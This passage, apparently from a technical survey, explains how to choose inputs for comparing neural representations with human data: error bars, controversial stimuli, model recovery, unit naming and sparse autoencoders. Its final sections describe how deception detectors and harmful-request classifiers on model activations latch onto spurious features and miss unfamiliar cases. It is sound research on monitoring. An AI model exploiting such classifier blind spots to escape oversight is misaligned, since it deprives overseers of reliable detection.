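When the method draws an input twice, the distance between the two copies is 0 in every system. Including that distance would raise all the scores, so they leave it out. A second difficulty is less obvious. Part of the variation is measurement noise, which belongs to a particular person's response to a particular input. Call the variance due to participants $\sigma_s^2$, the variance due to inputs $\sigma_c^2$ and the noise $\sigma_n^2$. Resampling gives approximately:

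| What the method resamples | Variance it estimates |
|---|---|
| Participants only | $V_s = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_n^2$ |
| Inputs only | $V_c = \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2$ |
| Both at once | $V_{sc} = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + 3\sigma_n^2$ |

Resampling both at once counts the noise three times. A combination of the three estimates cancels the surplus:

$$V = 2(V_s + V_c) - V_{sc} = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_c^2 + \sigma_n^2.$$

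For example, if the three variances are 0.0001, 0.0004 and 0.0002, the correct standard error is the square root of 0.0007, or about 0.026. Resampling participants and inputs together without the correction gives 0.033, and resampling only participants gives 0.017. The exact formula has small adjustments that disappear as the numbers of participants and inputs grow.

Tests that ignore the variation caused by the choice of inputs can often find differences between models that don't exist. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally good over 1,000 inputs, then compared them on smaller random selections. Tests that accounted only for variation between participants should have found a difference in 5% of cases, but with 40 participants they found one in up to 60%. Adding participants made this worse because it narrowed the margin of error without reducing the random variation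 from the choice of inputs. The corrected method was accurate with about 20 participants and 40 inputs or more.

These error bars apply to a population, which Schütt and colleagues define as the set of inputs from which the tested ones can be considered a random sample. For photographs drawn at random from a large collection, the population is whatever that collection represents, which excludes the kinds of photograph it lacks. If the researcher picked the photographs by hand, the error bars can still be calculated, but it is hard to say what population they apply to. An error bar on the average score also doesn't show how often the systems might disagree on rare members of the population.

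Sometimes an experiment already covers every input that its claim is about, so there are no other inputs to generalise to. Schütt and colleagues mention a study of finger movements that tested all five fingers, where resampling the fingers would serve no purpose.

When the reference is a network, there are no participants, so the researcher can resample only the inputs. If several copies of the network trained from different starting weights are available, the researcher can resample those in place of participants. For nearest-neighbour overlap, resampling with replacement distorts the score because a repeated input becomes its own nearest neighbour in both systems. The researcher can instead compute the overlap on many random halves of the set, with $k$ halved as well. The spread of those scores is roughly the standard error for the whole set. None of these methods removes chance similarity.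 With 100 inputs and 1,000 units, a score of 0.91 could have a narrow error bar and still be due entirely to chance.

### From the claim to the probe set

The finest distinction in the claim should determine the spacing between inputs, the neighbourhood size and the number of inputs, in that order. If the claim is that a model tells dog breeds apart as people do, the finest distinction is between two similar breeds, so the set needs several photographs of each breed and several breeds that people might confuse. Photographs of cats and trucks would not help test this claim, and would raise CKA by adding an easy distinction that both the model and people make.

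The neighbourhood must then be small enough to fit inside the finest category. Take 60 breeds in six groups, such as terriers and hounds, with ten photographs of each breed. A photograph has nine others of its own breed and 99 others of its own group. The formula $k/(g-1)$ gives the expected overlap for different levels of agreement:

| What the two systems share | $k = 9$ | $k = 99$ |
|---|---|---|
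| Groups and breeds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Groups only | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.17 |

The score can show whether the systems agree about breeds when $k = 9$, but not when $k = 99$. At $k = 9$, however, a score of 0.09 means perfect agreement about groups, although it looks like almost no agreement. Reporting the overlap at several values of $k$ shows where agreement begins to fail. A researcher comparing two sets of different sizes from the same population should keep the ratio of $k$ to the number of inputs the same. CKA and RSA have no neighbourhood size to adjust, so the researcher should compute them within each group or breed as well as over the whole set.

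The number of inputs needed depends on how the researcher obtains closely spaced ones. A random sample can have to be very large to contain them. If the distinction matters only among the closest 1 in 10,000 inputs, finding ten such neighbours for each input takes a sample of about 100,000. Deliberately building clusters of similar inputs achieves the same spacing with a few hundred. The clusters are then the units of the sample, so the researcher should choose them at random from a defined list that includes unfamiliar cases as well as common ones, and resample whole clusters to get the error bars. Forty clusters would be a sensible minimum by the guideline of Schütt and colleagues. Each comparison also needs enough inputs to keep the chance level low, or the researcher has to correct for it.

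Very similar inputs produce small differences that noise can easily hide, so the researcher should compute the noise ceiling separately for the finest distinction. If brain scans are consistent across people for groups of dogs but not for breeds, the study needs more repeated measurements of the same photographs, or a less noisy reference such as direct judgements of similarity.

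## Choosing inputs on which candidate systems disagree

To find out which of several candidate models is closest to the reference, a researcher needs inputs to which the candidates respond differently. A large and closely spaced probe set does not guarantee this. Suppose models A and B both predict that people will read a scrawled digit as a 7. If people do read it as a 7, the result supports both models equally, and if they read it as a 3, it counts equally against both. A response $r$ changes the odds between the models only through the ratio of the probabilities that they gave it:

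$$\frac{P(A\mid r)}{P(B\mid r)} = \frac{P(r\mid A)}{P(r\mid B)}\cdot\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}.$$

When the models make the same prediction, that ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many such inputs the researcher adds.

Accurate models agree on nearly all ordinary test inputs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, trained two networks that misclassified 0.47% and 0.64% of a standard set of handwritten digits. When two models choose different labels, at least one is wrong, so these two can disagree on at most 1.11% of the digits. A random sample of 100 would contain, on average, at most about one such image. The networks could still rely on different features. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image, without using the animals themselves. It would label ordinary photographs correctly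 because owners photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment.

Crossing the features would expose this network, but only if the researcher had thought of the camera as a possible feature. Controversial inputs are ones that researchers select or synthesise because candidate systems respond to them differently. Finding them doesn't require a list of rival features, because the systems' responses guide the search.

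### Synthesising an image that divides two models

Golan and colleagues compared nine models of digit recognition, and then seven models that sort small colour photographs into ten categories. They took the models two at a time. For models A and B and the digits 7 and 3, they searched for an image that A would classify as a 7 and B as a 3, using this score:

$$c(x)=\min\big\{p_A(7\mid x),\ 1-p_A(3\mid x),\ p_B(3\mid x),\ 1-p_B(7\mid x)\big\}.$$

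Here $p_A(7\mid x)$ is the probability that model A gives to image $x$ containing a 7. The score is high only if all four terms are high. The two subtracted terms are necessary because Golan and colleagues let the models detect several digits in one image, or none, as a person might. If both models gave both digits a probability of 0.9, they would agree completely, and the score would be 0.1. Without the subtracted terms, it would be 0.9.

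The search has four steps:

1. Start from an image of random noise, so that any recognisable shape in the result comes from the models and not from the experimenter.
2. Estimate how a small change in each pixel would affect the score, and change the pixels in the direction that raises it. Golan and colleagues replaced the minimum with a smooth approximation, which they sharpened in three stages.
3. Repeat until the score stops improving.
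4. If the score is below 0.85, start again from new noise, up to five times. Golan and colleagues accepted images with a score of at least 0.75.

People see the images only after the search has finished, so the search needs no human judgements. What people then report can agree with at most one of the two models.

Golan and colleagues selected 20 synthesised images for each of the 36 pairs of their nine models and added 100 ordinary images of digits, for a total of 820 images. Thirty people rated how likely it was that each image contained each of the ten digits. A model's score was the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people. In the experiment with photographs, two groups of 30 people each saw 420 synthesised images and 60 ordinary ones.

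On digits, the best model learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that best accounts for a given image. A simple model that compares pixels with stored examples came second. Five conventional classifiers, which learn only to assign labels, were significantly worse than the four leading models. On photographs, the best model was a hybrid trained both to classify images and to model their distribution, and the pixel-comparison model came last. No model reached the noise ceiling in either experiment.

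Many images on which two conventional classifiers disagreed looked meaningless to people, although each network detected a digit with high confidence. One of the networks made this error even though it had been trained on many images without digits.

The models ranked differently on ordinary images. The two leading digit models predicted people's responses to ordinary digits less well than the conventional classifiers did, and a conventional classifier also best predicted responses to ordinary photographs. Since about 88% of the images in each experiment were synthesised, the overall rankings mostly reflect performance on those images. Golan and colleagues conclude that none of the models is equivalent to human recognition, because an equivalent model would have ranked first on both kinds of image.

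### Designing a whole set of faces

An RSA score depends on the distances between inputs, so searching for one controversial image at a time is not enough. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022) optimised a whole set of faces using Bayesian experimental design, a method of choosing experiments by how well their expected results would separate the hypotheses.

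The candidates were six networks with the same architecture, VGG-16, but different training. One learned to recognise objects, two to identify faces, and two to compress and reconstruct faces. In each of these pairs, one network was trained on real photographs and the other on synthetic faces. The sixth learned inverse rendering, or recovering the settings a graphics program used to produce a synthetic face.

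For each model $m$, suppose that $m$ is the true account of human judgement. Let $r_P(m,m)$ be the correlation, over the probe set $P$, between the distances predicted by two copies of $m$ trained from different starting weights. Let $r_P(m,m')$ be the correlation between the distances of $m$ and those of a rival $m'$. The search maximises

$$U(P)=\sum_m p(m)\,f\Big(r_P(m,m)-\max_{m'\neq m} r_P(m,m')\Big),\qquad f(x)=-e^{-10x},$$

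where $p(m)$ is the prior probability of each model, one sixth here. The quantity in brackets is the true model's lead over its best rival. The function $f$ gives most weight to models that the experiment would still confuse. Raising a lead from −0.1 to 0.1 adds about 2.35 to $f$, whereas raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 adds only 0.36. In the full version, Golan and colleagues treat each layer in turn as the true one and compare it with the best-matching layer of every network. The set therefore separates whole networks rather than neighbouring layers of one network.

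They compared this set with two others. Each of the three sets contained 72 pairs of synthetic faces. A different group of 30 people judged each set, arranging six pairs at a time by how different the two faces in each pair looked.

| Set | How the faces were chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn at random from the face generator | No network beat all the others |
| Systematic | Pairs evenly spaced from identical to very different | No network beat all the others |
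| Controversial | Optimised to separate the six networks | Inverse rendering beat the other five |

The systematic set resembles what a careful experimenter might build by hand. People judged it very consistently, so the noise ceiling was high, but every network came close to that ceiling. Inverse rendering again ranked first on a second controversial set, which started from different random faces.

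Golan and colleagues warn that a score on a controversial set is a "test statistic" for comparing models, not an absolute benchmark. The search is designed to find faces on which some candidates must fail, and the faces it finds depend on the candidates. A low score on them therefore doesn't show that a network is a poor account of how people judge ordinary faces. Adding a seventh network would change the optimised set and therefore the scores of the original six.

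They also caution that inverse rendering had an advantage, because the network had trained on faces from the same generator that produced the test faces. A larger study supports this caution. Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, tested the same six training schemes on 864 people with three kinds of face, using 12 random and 12 controversial sets of each kind:

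| Faces | Random sets | Controversial sets |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, seen from the front | No significant differences | Four networks, including inverse rendering, beat the other two |
| Synthetic, with varied head pose | Some significant differences, with three networks ahead | Inverse rendering and reconstruction of real photographs beat the rest |
| Photorealistic | Identification of real faces beat the rest | Identification of real faces and object recognition beat the rest |

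Inverse rendering was no longer the only best-performing model on frontal faces, and it was not among the best on photorealistic ones. Controversial sets made the comparison more sensitive, but the result still applied only to the kind of face tested.

### Testing a probe set by model recovery

When a comparison finds no difference between models, either the models match the reference equally well or the inputs could not reveal the difference. Model recovery checks the second possibility. It can be run before anyone collects data from the reference:

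1. Choose one candidate to stand in for the reference.
2. Simulate its responses to the planned probe inputs, preferably with a copy trained from different starting weights, and add as much noise as the real data will contain.
3. Run the planned analysis on the simulated responses, with every candidate competing.
4. Record whether the stand-in wins.
5. Repeat many times with each candidate as the stand-in.

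The recovery accuracy is the share of simulations in which the stand-in wins. Guessing would give 1 divided by the number of candidates. A table of which model wins for each stand-in contains more information. In this invented example, each of three models generates the data 100 times:

| Model that generated the data | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 90 | 2 |
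| C | 55 | 5 | 40 |

Recovery accuracy is 225/300, or 75%. If the three models are equally plausible beforehand and one of them is true, the probability that A is true after it wins the real experiment is only 95/158, or 60%. A win for C would be much stronger evidence, since the probability that C is true would then be 40/44, or 91%.

In both face studies, controversial sets gave higher recovery accuracy than random ones. Guo and colleagues generated 36 controversial sets for each kind of face, excluded those with visible faults, and kept 12 based on recovery accuracy. An auditor can similarly plant a known difference in a model and check that the probe set detects it.

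Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used recovery to compare kinds of image. They replaced brain recordings with the activity of known networks and tested whether a fitted linear mapping and CKA would identify the right architecture among six. They measured how clearly it stood out with an identifiability index:

$$I=\frac{s_{\text{true}}-\bar s_{\text{others}}}{s_{\text{true}}+\bar s_{\text{others}}},$$

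where $s_{\text{true}}$ is the score of the correct architecture and $\bar s_{\text{others}}$ is the average score of the rest. Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give an index of 0.14, and scores of 0.8 and 0.75 give 0.03.

Images of synthetic objects, labelled photographs and web images were all better for identifying the true architecture than images of texture and noise. This held even for early layers, although neuroscientists often use textures and noise to study early visual areas. Web images worked as well as the networks' training photographs, and often better.

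The number of images may explain part of this result. The texture set had only 135 images, while the others had 3,000 or more, and CKA gives wrong models high scores by chance when there are few inputs. The finding doesn't conflict with the success of synthesised images in the digit study, because the textures, though unnatural, weren't chosen to make these six networks disagree.

Recovery was imperfect even with no noise and the true architecture among the candidates. CKA always ranked the right architecture first, but the linear mapping sometimes ranked CORnet-S first when the target was ResNet18. A neuroscientist who made this error about a brain would wrongly infer that the brain had recurrent connections, which feed activity back into earlier stages of processing. When Han and colleagues removed the exact architecture from the candidates and tested only whether the target was convolutional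 or a transformer, the scores of the two families overlapped in many layers. Han and colleagues call for stimuli designed to separate particular architectures. For example, an interaction between distant parts of an image might distinguish a densely connected network from one with only local connections.

### How flexible fitting hides the true model

Real human data are noisy, which makes recovery harder. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a recovery test with realistic noise on 20 image networks. They began with 4.5 million human judgements, in each of which a person had seen three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. For each network they fitted a matrix of weights $W$ to these judgements. If $X$ holds the network's representations, the similarities between the images are

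$$S=(XW)(XW)^{\mathsf T},$$

and the probability that image $a$ is the odd one out rises with $S_{bc}$, the similarity of the other two.

Avitan and Golan then used each fitted network in turn to simulate the human participants. They adjusted the network's randomness until its responses were as consistent as those of the real participants, who matched the majority choice of the other participants 67.8% of the time. They sampled responses from it, fitted all 20 networks to those responses from scratch, and tested their predictions on images left out of the fit. With thousands of simulated trials, the network that had generated the responses predicted them best less than 20% of the time. At 100,000 trials, which they regard as typical of a small-scale experiment, it did so less than half the time. Even with 4.2 million trials, the rate stayed below 80%. When they added ten more networks, it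 levelled off near 70%.

Fitting causes this problem because it can remove the differences the comparison is meant to detect. For example, suppose two invented models both register an object's shape $s$ and its size $t$, which vary independently and have equal variance. Model 1 has the representation $(3s, t)$ and model 2 has $(s, 3t)$. Linear CKA between them is 18/82, or 0.22, so the models are easy to tell apart. But a fitted mapping can divide model 1's first response by three and multiply its second by three, which reproduces model 2 exactly. Each model then predicts the other's responses perfectly, even on held-out inputs, and no choice of objects can separate them.

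Fitting moved all 20 networks' distances towards the human pattern, which made the networks more alike but not equal, because they did not contain identical information. Networks that had to change a lot to match people were among the hardest to recover, probably because each fit starts from the network's original representation and penalizes large changes. A network that needed a large change has to make it again from the simulated data, while a rival that was already close to the human pattern has less to learn. Networks whose fitted representations varied along many directions were also harder to recover. Recovery did not improve when Avitan and Golan reduced every network to 500 features, so the number of weights was not the cause.

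They also restricted the fitting, for example by allowing only one weight per unit or none. This made the true network easier to identify but predicted real human judgements less accurately. With the full matrix, several networks came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others. A researcher can reasonably use the full matrix if the only goal is to predict human choices, but should accept less accurate predictions if the goal is to identify which network's representations resemble a person's.

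Avitan and Golan suggest that inputs designed to provoke disagreement might ease this trade-off. Their triplets were random, so they did not test this. Their figures are specific to this task and this group of networks, and brain recordings might give different ones.

### Are synthesised inputs too unnatural?

One objection to controversial inputs is that they can look like noise, and people never encounter such images. Models that differ on these images may still behave alike on everything people see, so the difference may not matter.

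Sentences provide the best evidence on this, because researchers can find controversial ones in ordinary text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine language models, from simple tables of word pairs to GPT-2. The researchers showed 100 people pairs of eight-word sentences and asked which sentence they would be more likely to encounter. Each model's predictions came from the probabilities it gave the sentences.

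| Sentence pairs | Result |
|---|---|
| Random sentences from the website Reddit | No significant differences between models |
| Reddit sentences selected because two models disagreed | Many significant differences, and six models fell below the noise ceiling |
| Sentences altered word by word until two models disagreed | Larger differences, and the three weakest models fell far below chance |

One of the selected pairs was "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand" and "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him". GPT-2 assigned a higher probability to the second sentence, and another model, ELECTRA, to the first. All ten people who saw the pair chose the first. Both sentences came from real comments, so finding a pair that revealed differences between the models did not require artificial text.

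Researchers can also limit what synthesised inputs look like. In the face studies, the optimised images had to remain recognisable as faces. Guo and colleagues found that, within each kind of face, controversial sets mostly preserved the networks' ranking and widened the gaps between them. For one pair of networks on faces with varied poses, the gap in transformed correlation grew from 0.07 on random sets to 0.31 on controversial ones. This supports the objection in one respect, because the size of a gap on controversial inputs is weak evidence of its size in ordinary use.

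The digit study is less reassuring, because the models that led on synthesised images trailed on ordinary ones. Golan and colleagues defend the synthesised images as a severe test of how a model generalises beyond its training data, but accept that natural images will always be necessary. They also started the search from real digits instead of noise and judged by eye that the leading model kept its advantage, but did not repeat the human experiment with those images.

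People's responses to very strange inputs can be hard to interpret. In pilot runs with photographs, some participants reported no object in any image that wasn't natural. Golan and colleagues then told participants that every image contained hints of at least one object and offered a bonus for detecting difficult ones. The human responses used as a reference therefore partly reflect these instructions. Strange images can still be meaningful to people, however. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) cites evidence that small changes designed with robust networks can alter what people see, while those designed with standard networks do not.

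The objection is strongest against using synthesised inputs alone. A researcher can first search a large natural collection for inputs on which the models disagree, synthesise others only if the search finds too few, and also test a random natural sample. The random sample provides an estimate of how well each model does on ordinary inputs, and the controversial inputs help determine which model is closer to the reference when they differ.

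### Disagreements that the search cannot find

The search finds disagreements only among the candidates included. If every candidate mistakes a certain kind of scribble for a 7, the controversiality score for that scribble stays near 0, although people would reject all their answers. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues call for other procedures to find failures common to all models. Recovery has the same limitation, because it assumes that one of the candidates is true, and none of them is in a real comparison with people. Avitan and Golan therefore treat successful recovery as necessary but not sufficient for a reliable comparison.

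Inputs that divide one group of models do tend to divide others. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, measured agreement separately for each input. They learned a rotation for each of $N$ models that brought its representations as close as possible to a shared average, and then applied the rotations to new inputs. The agreement on input $j$ is

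$$S_j=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\neq q}\cos\big(y_{pj},\,y_{qj}\big),$$

where $y_{pj}$ is model $p$'s rotated representation of that input. Images that divided convolutional networks also tended to divide transformers, and those that divided small models tended to divide large ones. The pattern was weaker for language models, and for images it largely disappeared when the networks were untrained. Images with low agreement were often cluttered, ambiguous or unusual.

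A researcher can therefore expect many controversial images to remain useful for testing new candidates. Saha and colleagues also describe an earlier finding by Hosseini and colleagues that models diverged from human brains on the inputs where the models disagreed most with each other. These are tendencies across many inputs, and they don't rule out an error that all the models share.

The search can also find disagreements only among the inputs it covers. Golan, Siegelman and colleagues used only eight-word English sentences, which may be too short to test how models handle grammatical links between distant words. Similarly, a search over frontal faces can't reveal whether two networks differ on profiles. Even within its range, a search that follows the local slope of the score can stop before reaching the most controversial input. If a search finds no disagreement, the models may agree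 everywhere, or the search may have missed the inputs on which they differ.

Searching from more starting points and adding more varied candidates reduces these risks. To look for errors that all the candidates share, the researcher has to collect the reference's responses to inputs on which the candidates agree. A random sample of ordinary inputs will contain many such inputs.

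## Finding a named concept with labelled examples

RSA and CKA compare whole representations, but safety researchers often ask about one concept. For instance, they may want to know whether some part of a model's activity separates deceptive responses from honest ones. They then compare that activity with human judgements about which inputs involve the concept.

Researchers can start with a part of the model, collect the inputs that activate it most, and name it after whatever those inputs share. Or they can start with the concept, label inputs that do and don't involve it, and train a simple classifier to predict the labels from the model's representations. Most papers call this classifier a probe, but calling it an activation classifier avoids confusion with probe inputs. With either method, researchers can choose the wrong name, because the inputs they choose usually have more than one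 thing in common.

### Naming a unit from the inputs that activate it most

A researcher can name a single unit or a direction, which is a weighted combination of units. For a direction with weights $v$, the activation of an input with representation $x$ is the dot product $v\cdot x$. The researcher sorts the probe inputs by activation and examines the top few.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual units in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They used 624,712 sentences from four collections. The top sentences for unit 221 in the Quora collection were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events and began with a date, while those from novels described characters pulling documents, business cards and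 walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. Someone with only one of these collections would have found a clear pattern and given the unit a misleading name.

Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a unit, 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, and 14% of the sets drawn at random. Nobody expects a random direction to encode a concept, so a clear pattern in a unit's top ten sentences is weak evidence that the unit encodes one. The units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

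Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a subject. The four collections also occupy different regions, so the furthest sentences in each come from a different group of neighbours. Annotators add to the problem by seeing patterns too readily.

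Some directions did have a meaning that held across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common across the groups. In any single collection, 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% showed a trend in all four. Multiplying the four rates gives about 0.5%, the share expected if the trends in the collections were unrelated, so a minority of the trends do hold across collections.

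Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) instead uses one large corpus drawn from many sources, and reports that each unit's top inputs came from at least two of them. It notes that the illusion could still occur if a unit's strongest inputs all came from one kind of text, so counting the sources among the top inputs is a useful check even with a mixed corpus.

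Labelled images make naming more systematic, but the name still depends on the image collection. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested an established method that names each unit after the labelled object that best matches its responses. The study applied the method to a scene classifier using two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 of the 123 units received very different names. For example, the method named unit 239 a pool-table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal.

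Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest choosing probe inputs that resemble the model's training data. This makes sense for describing how a model handles familiar inputs, but safety claims are often about unfamiliar ones.

The size of the collection matters as well. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured match can be from the true one. Suppose there are $m$ candidate names and $n$ probe inputs drawn at random. If the score is accuracy, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every candidate's score is within

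$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2m/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true value. Another common score is the AUC, the probability that a random input with the concept gets a higher activation than a random input without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance. For the AUC, $n$ in the formula becomes $n\rho(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the share of inputs that contain the concept.

With 1,000 candidate names, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the margin for accuracy is 0.02. For the AUC of a concept that appears in one image in 1,000, the margin is 0.73, which is too wide to guarantee much. Reducing that margin to 0.1 would take about 530,000 images, or a collection with more examples of the concept. Using accuracy instead doesn't help with concepts this rare, because a unit that never responds would be 99.9% accurate.

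Yan and colleagues also propose a check that works with any naming method. They resample the images with replacement 100 times, name the unit each time, and collect names, starting with the most frequent, until they cover 95 of the 100 runs. If one name is enough, the unit's name is stable within that collection. But resampling the Quora questions could not have produced the sentences about historical events, so this check doesn't replace a second collection.

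### Sparse autoencoders depend on their training data

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activity into many candidate directions. It converts a representation $x$ into a longer list $z$, whose entries are called latents, and then rebuilds the representation from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

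Training adjusts the weights $W$ and offsets $b$ to bring $\hat x$ close to $x$. In this version, TopK keeps only the largest entries and ReLU sets any negative ones to 0, so each input can use only a few latents. *Position* (2025) explains this limit by noting that a whole dataset may contain many concepts, but a single sentence or image contains few. In practice, many latents respond to something a person can name. Each latent has its own direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$.

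A researcher who uses an autoencoder chooses inputs twice, first to train it and then to name its latents. The training inputs affect which concepts get a latent. A 2024 Alignment Forum post, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, shows this with the refusal direction, which is a chat model's average activity on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones. The experiment used one small chat model and two autoencoders of the same design. Each autoencoder was trained on 400 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one on web text and the other on conversations with chatbots.

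It took more than 32 latents from the web-text autoencoder to approximate the refusal direction better than a single latent from the chat autoencoder did. The closest web-text latent seemed to respond to any mention of harm, such as the word "bomb", while the chat latent responded at the end of harmful requests. This is probably because web text often mentions harm but rarely contains harmful requests, so an autoencoder with a limited number of latents gains little from using one to represent them. However, the experiment included only one autoencoder per dataset, and chance strongly affects what an autoencoder learns.

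Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on identical data from different random starting weights. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents per autoencoder, only 30% had a counterpart in the other autoencoder. They conclude that the latents are a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a complete list of what the model uses.

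More data makes the latents more reproducible, even after the autoencoder's overall performance has levelled off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with one trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered if its closest partner was the same by the weights that read it from the activity and the weights that write it back, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both. For the language model Gemma 2 2B, the results for two designs were:

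| Training tokens | Recovered latents, BatchTopK design | Recovered latents, ReLU design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

All these autoencoders rebuilt the model's activity nearly as well as the largest one. At 5 million tokens, one latent responded to medical topics, and the matching latent in the largest autoencoder responded to mathematical expressions and code.

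Ghosh and colleagues also held the amount of activity fixed and changed which activity they kept. Choosing varied examples instead of random ones made the latents easier to describe in 79% of comparisons, but generally made reconstruction worse. A set of latents with clear names may therefore be a less faithful account of the model's usual activity.

Training an autoencoder on text that the model wrote doesn't reliably help. Cho, Oh and colleagues (*FaithfulSAE*, 2025) reasoned that unfamiliar text might lead an autoencoder to learn latents that don't reflect the model. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders with different starting weights shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, and 13% to 22% when trained on sets of instructions, which the model had not been trained to follow. But in all five models for which they also tested web text, autoencoders trained on a standard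 web collection shared slightly more latents than those trained on the model's own text.

An auditor who finds no latent for a concept can't conclude that the model lacks it. The training text may have contained too few examples of the concept, or another training run might have produced a latent for it. When the auditor already knows which concept to look for, using labelled examples is a more direct way to find it.

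### How labelled examples define a direction

To train an activation classifier, a researcher records the representation $x$ of each labelled input at a chosen layer and fits weights $w$ and an offset $b$. The most common choice is logistic regression, which gives the probability of the concept as

$$P(\text{concept}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

The weights $w$ are the direction, and $w\cdot x+b$ is the input's score. A score above 0 means the classifier gives the concept a more than 50% chance of being present. A simpler method takes the direction to be the average representation of the inputs with the concept minus the average of those without it.

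Both methods find whatever separates the two groups of examples. Take an invented model that represents each response as $(d,\,3t)$. Here $d$ is 1 if the model intends to deceive and −1 if it is honest, and $t$ is 1 if it is playing a character and −1 if it is speaking as itself. In the training examples, every deceptive response comes from a character and every honest one does not. The classifier therefore sees only the patterns (1, 3) and (−1, −3). Either method gives weights proportional to (1, 3), so the score is proportional to $d+9t$:

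| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Deceptive, playing a character | 10 |
| Honest, playing a character | 8 |
| Deceptive, speaking as itself | −8 |
| Honest, speaking as itself | −10 |

The classifier is perfect on responses like those in training. On an equal mix of all four kinds, it is right half the time, because it flags every response from a character and no others. If the new deceptive responses all come from the model speaking as itself and the honest ones all come from characters, the AUC is 0, whereas guessing would give 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 therefore suggests that the classifier relies on a feature that went with deception in the training examples but goes with honesty in the test examples, or the reverse.

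The invented model does represent deceptive intent, and adding the two missing kinds of response to the training set in equal numbers would reveal it. The difference between the averages would then be (2, 0), which has no component for the character. This is the same remedy as crossing shape and texture in an RSA experiment.

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such correlations using generated sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made two of the concepts increasingly correlated in the training data, for example by adding more positive sentences about science. Activation classifiers identified the concepts just as well until the correlation passed 0.5. They then got worse, but still did better than sparse autoencoders until about 0.9. One kind of autoencoder, trained on the differences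 between pairs of sentences in which concepts changed, performed consistently over the whole range.

A direction that predicts a concept may not give control over it. Mueller and colleagues found that most latents of their autoencoders responded to only one of four concepts, but raising a latent's activity often changed several concepts in the model's output.

Comparing two directions by their angle can also be misleading. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained classifiers for 32 visual concepts on ADE20k and again on Pascal. The two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But different directions can still rank inputs alike, so the low similarity doesn't prove that a name such as "box" refers to different things in the two datasets.

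A researcher should compare two classifiers' scores on new inputs to find out whether they have learned the same concept, because classifiers with very different weights can give strongly correlated scores. For example, if two units vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, classifiers with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the first unit accounts for most of the variation in both.

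*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives separate directions from several kinds of refusal and non-compliance. The directions differ geometrically, but adding any of them to the model's activations has a similar effect, making the model refuse more often even when the request is harmless.

### Classifiers that recognise the form of a request

A classifier trained to detect harmful requests can learn the wrong contrast. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using seven models' representations of them. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but detected between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in two unfamiliar sets.

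The training data offered an easy shortcut. A method that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the language model, was usually more than 95% accurate on the original datasets. Wang and colleagues then tested which features the activation classifiers relied on:

1. They rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones of the same form, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. The classifiers recognised only 8% to 37% of these as harmless.
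2. They paraphrased the harmless versions to change their form. In the models and datasets they tested, the classifiers now recognised 83% to 100% as harmless.
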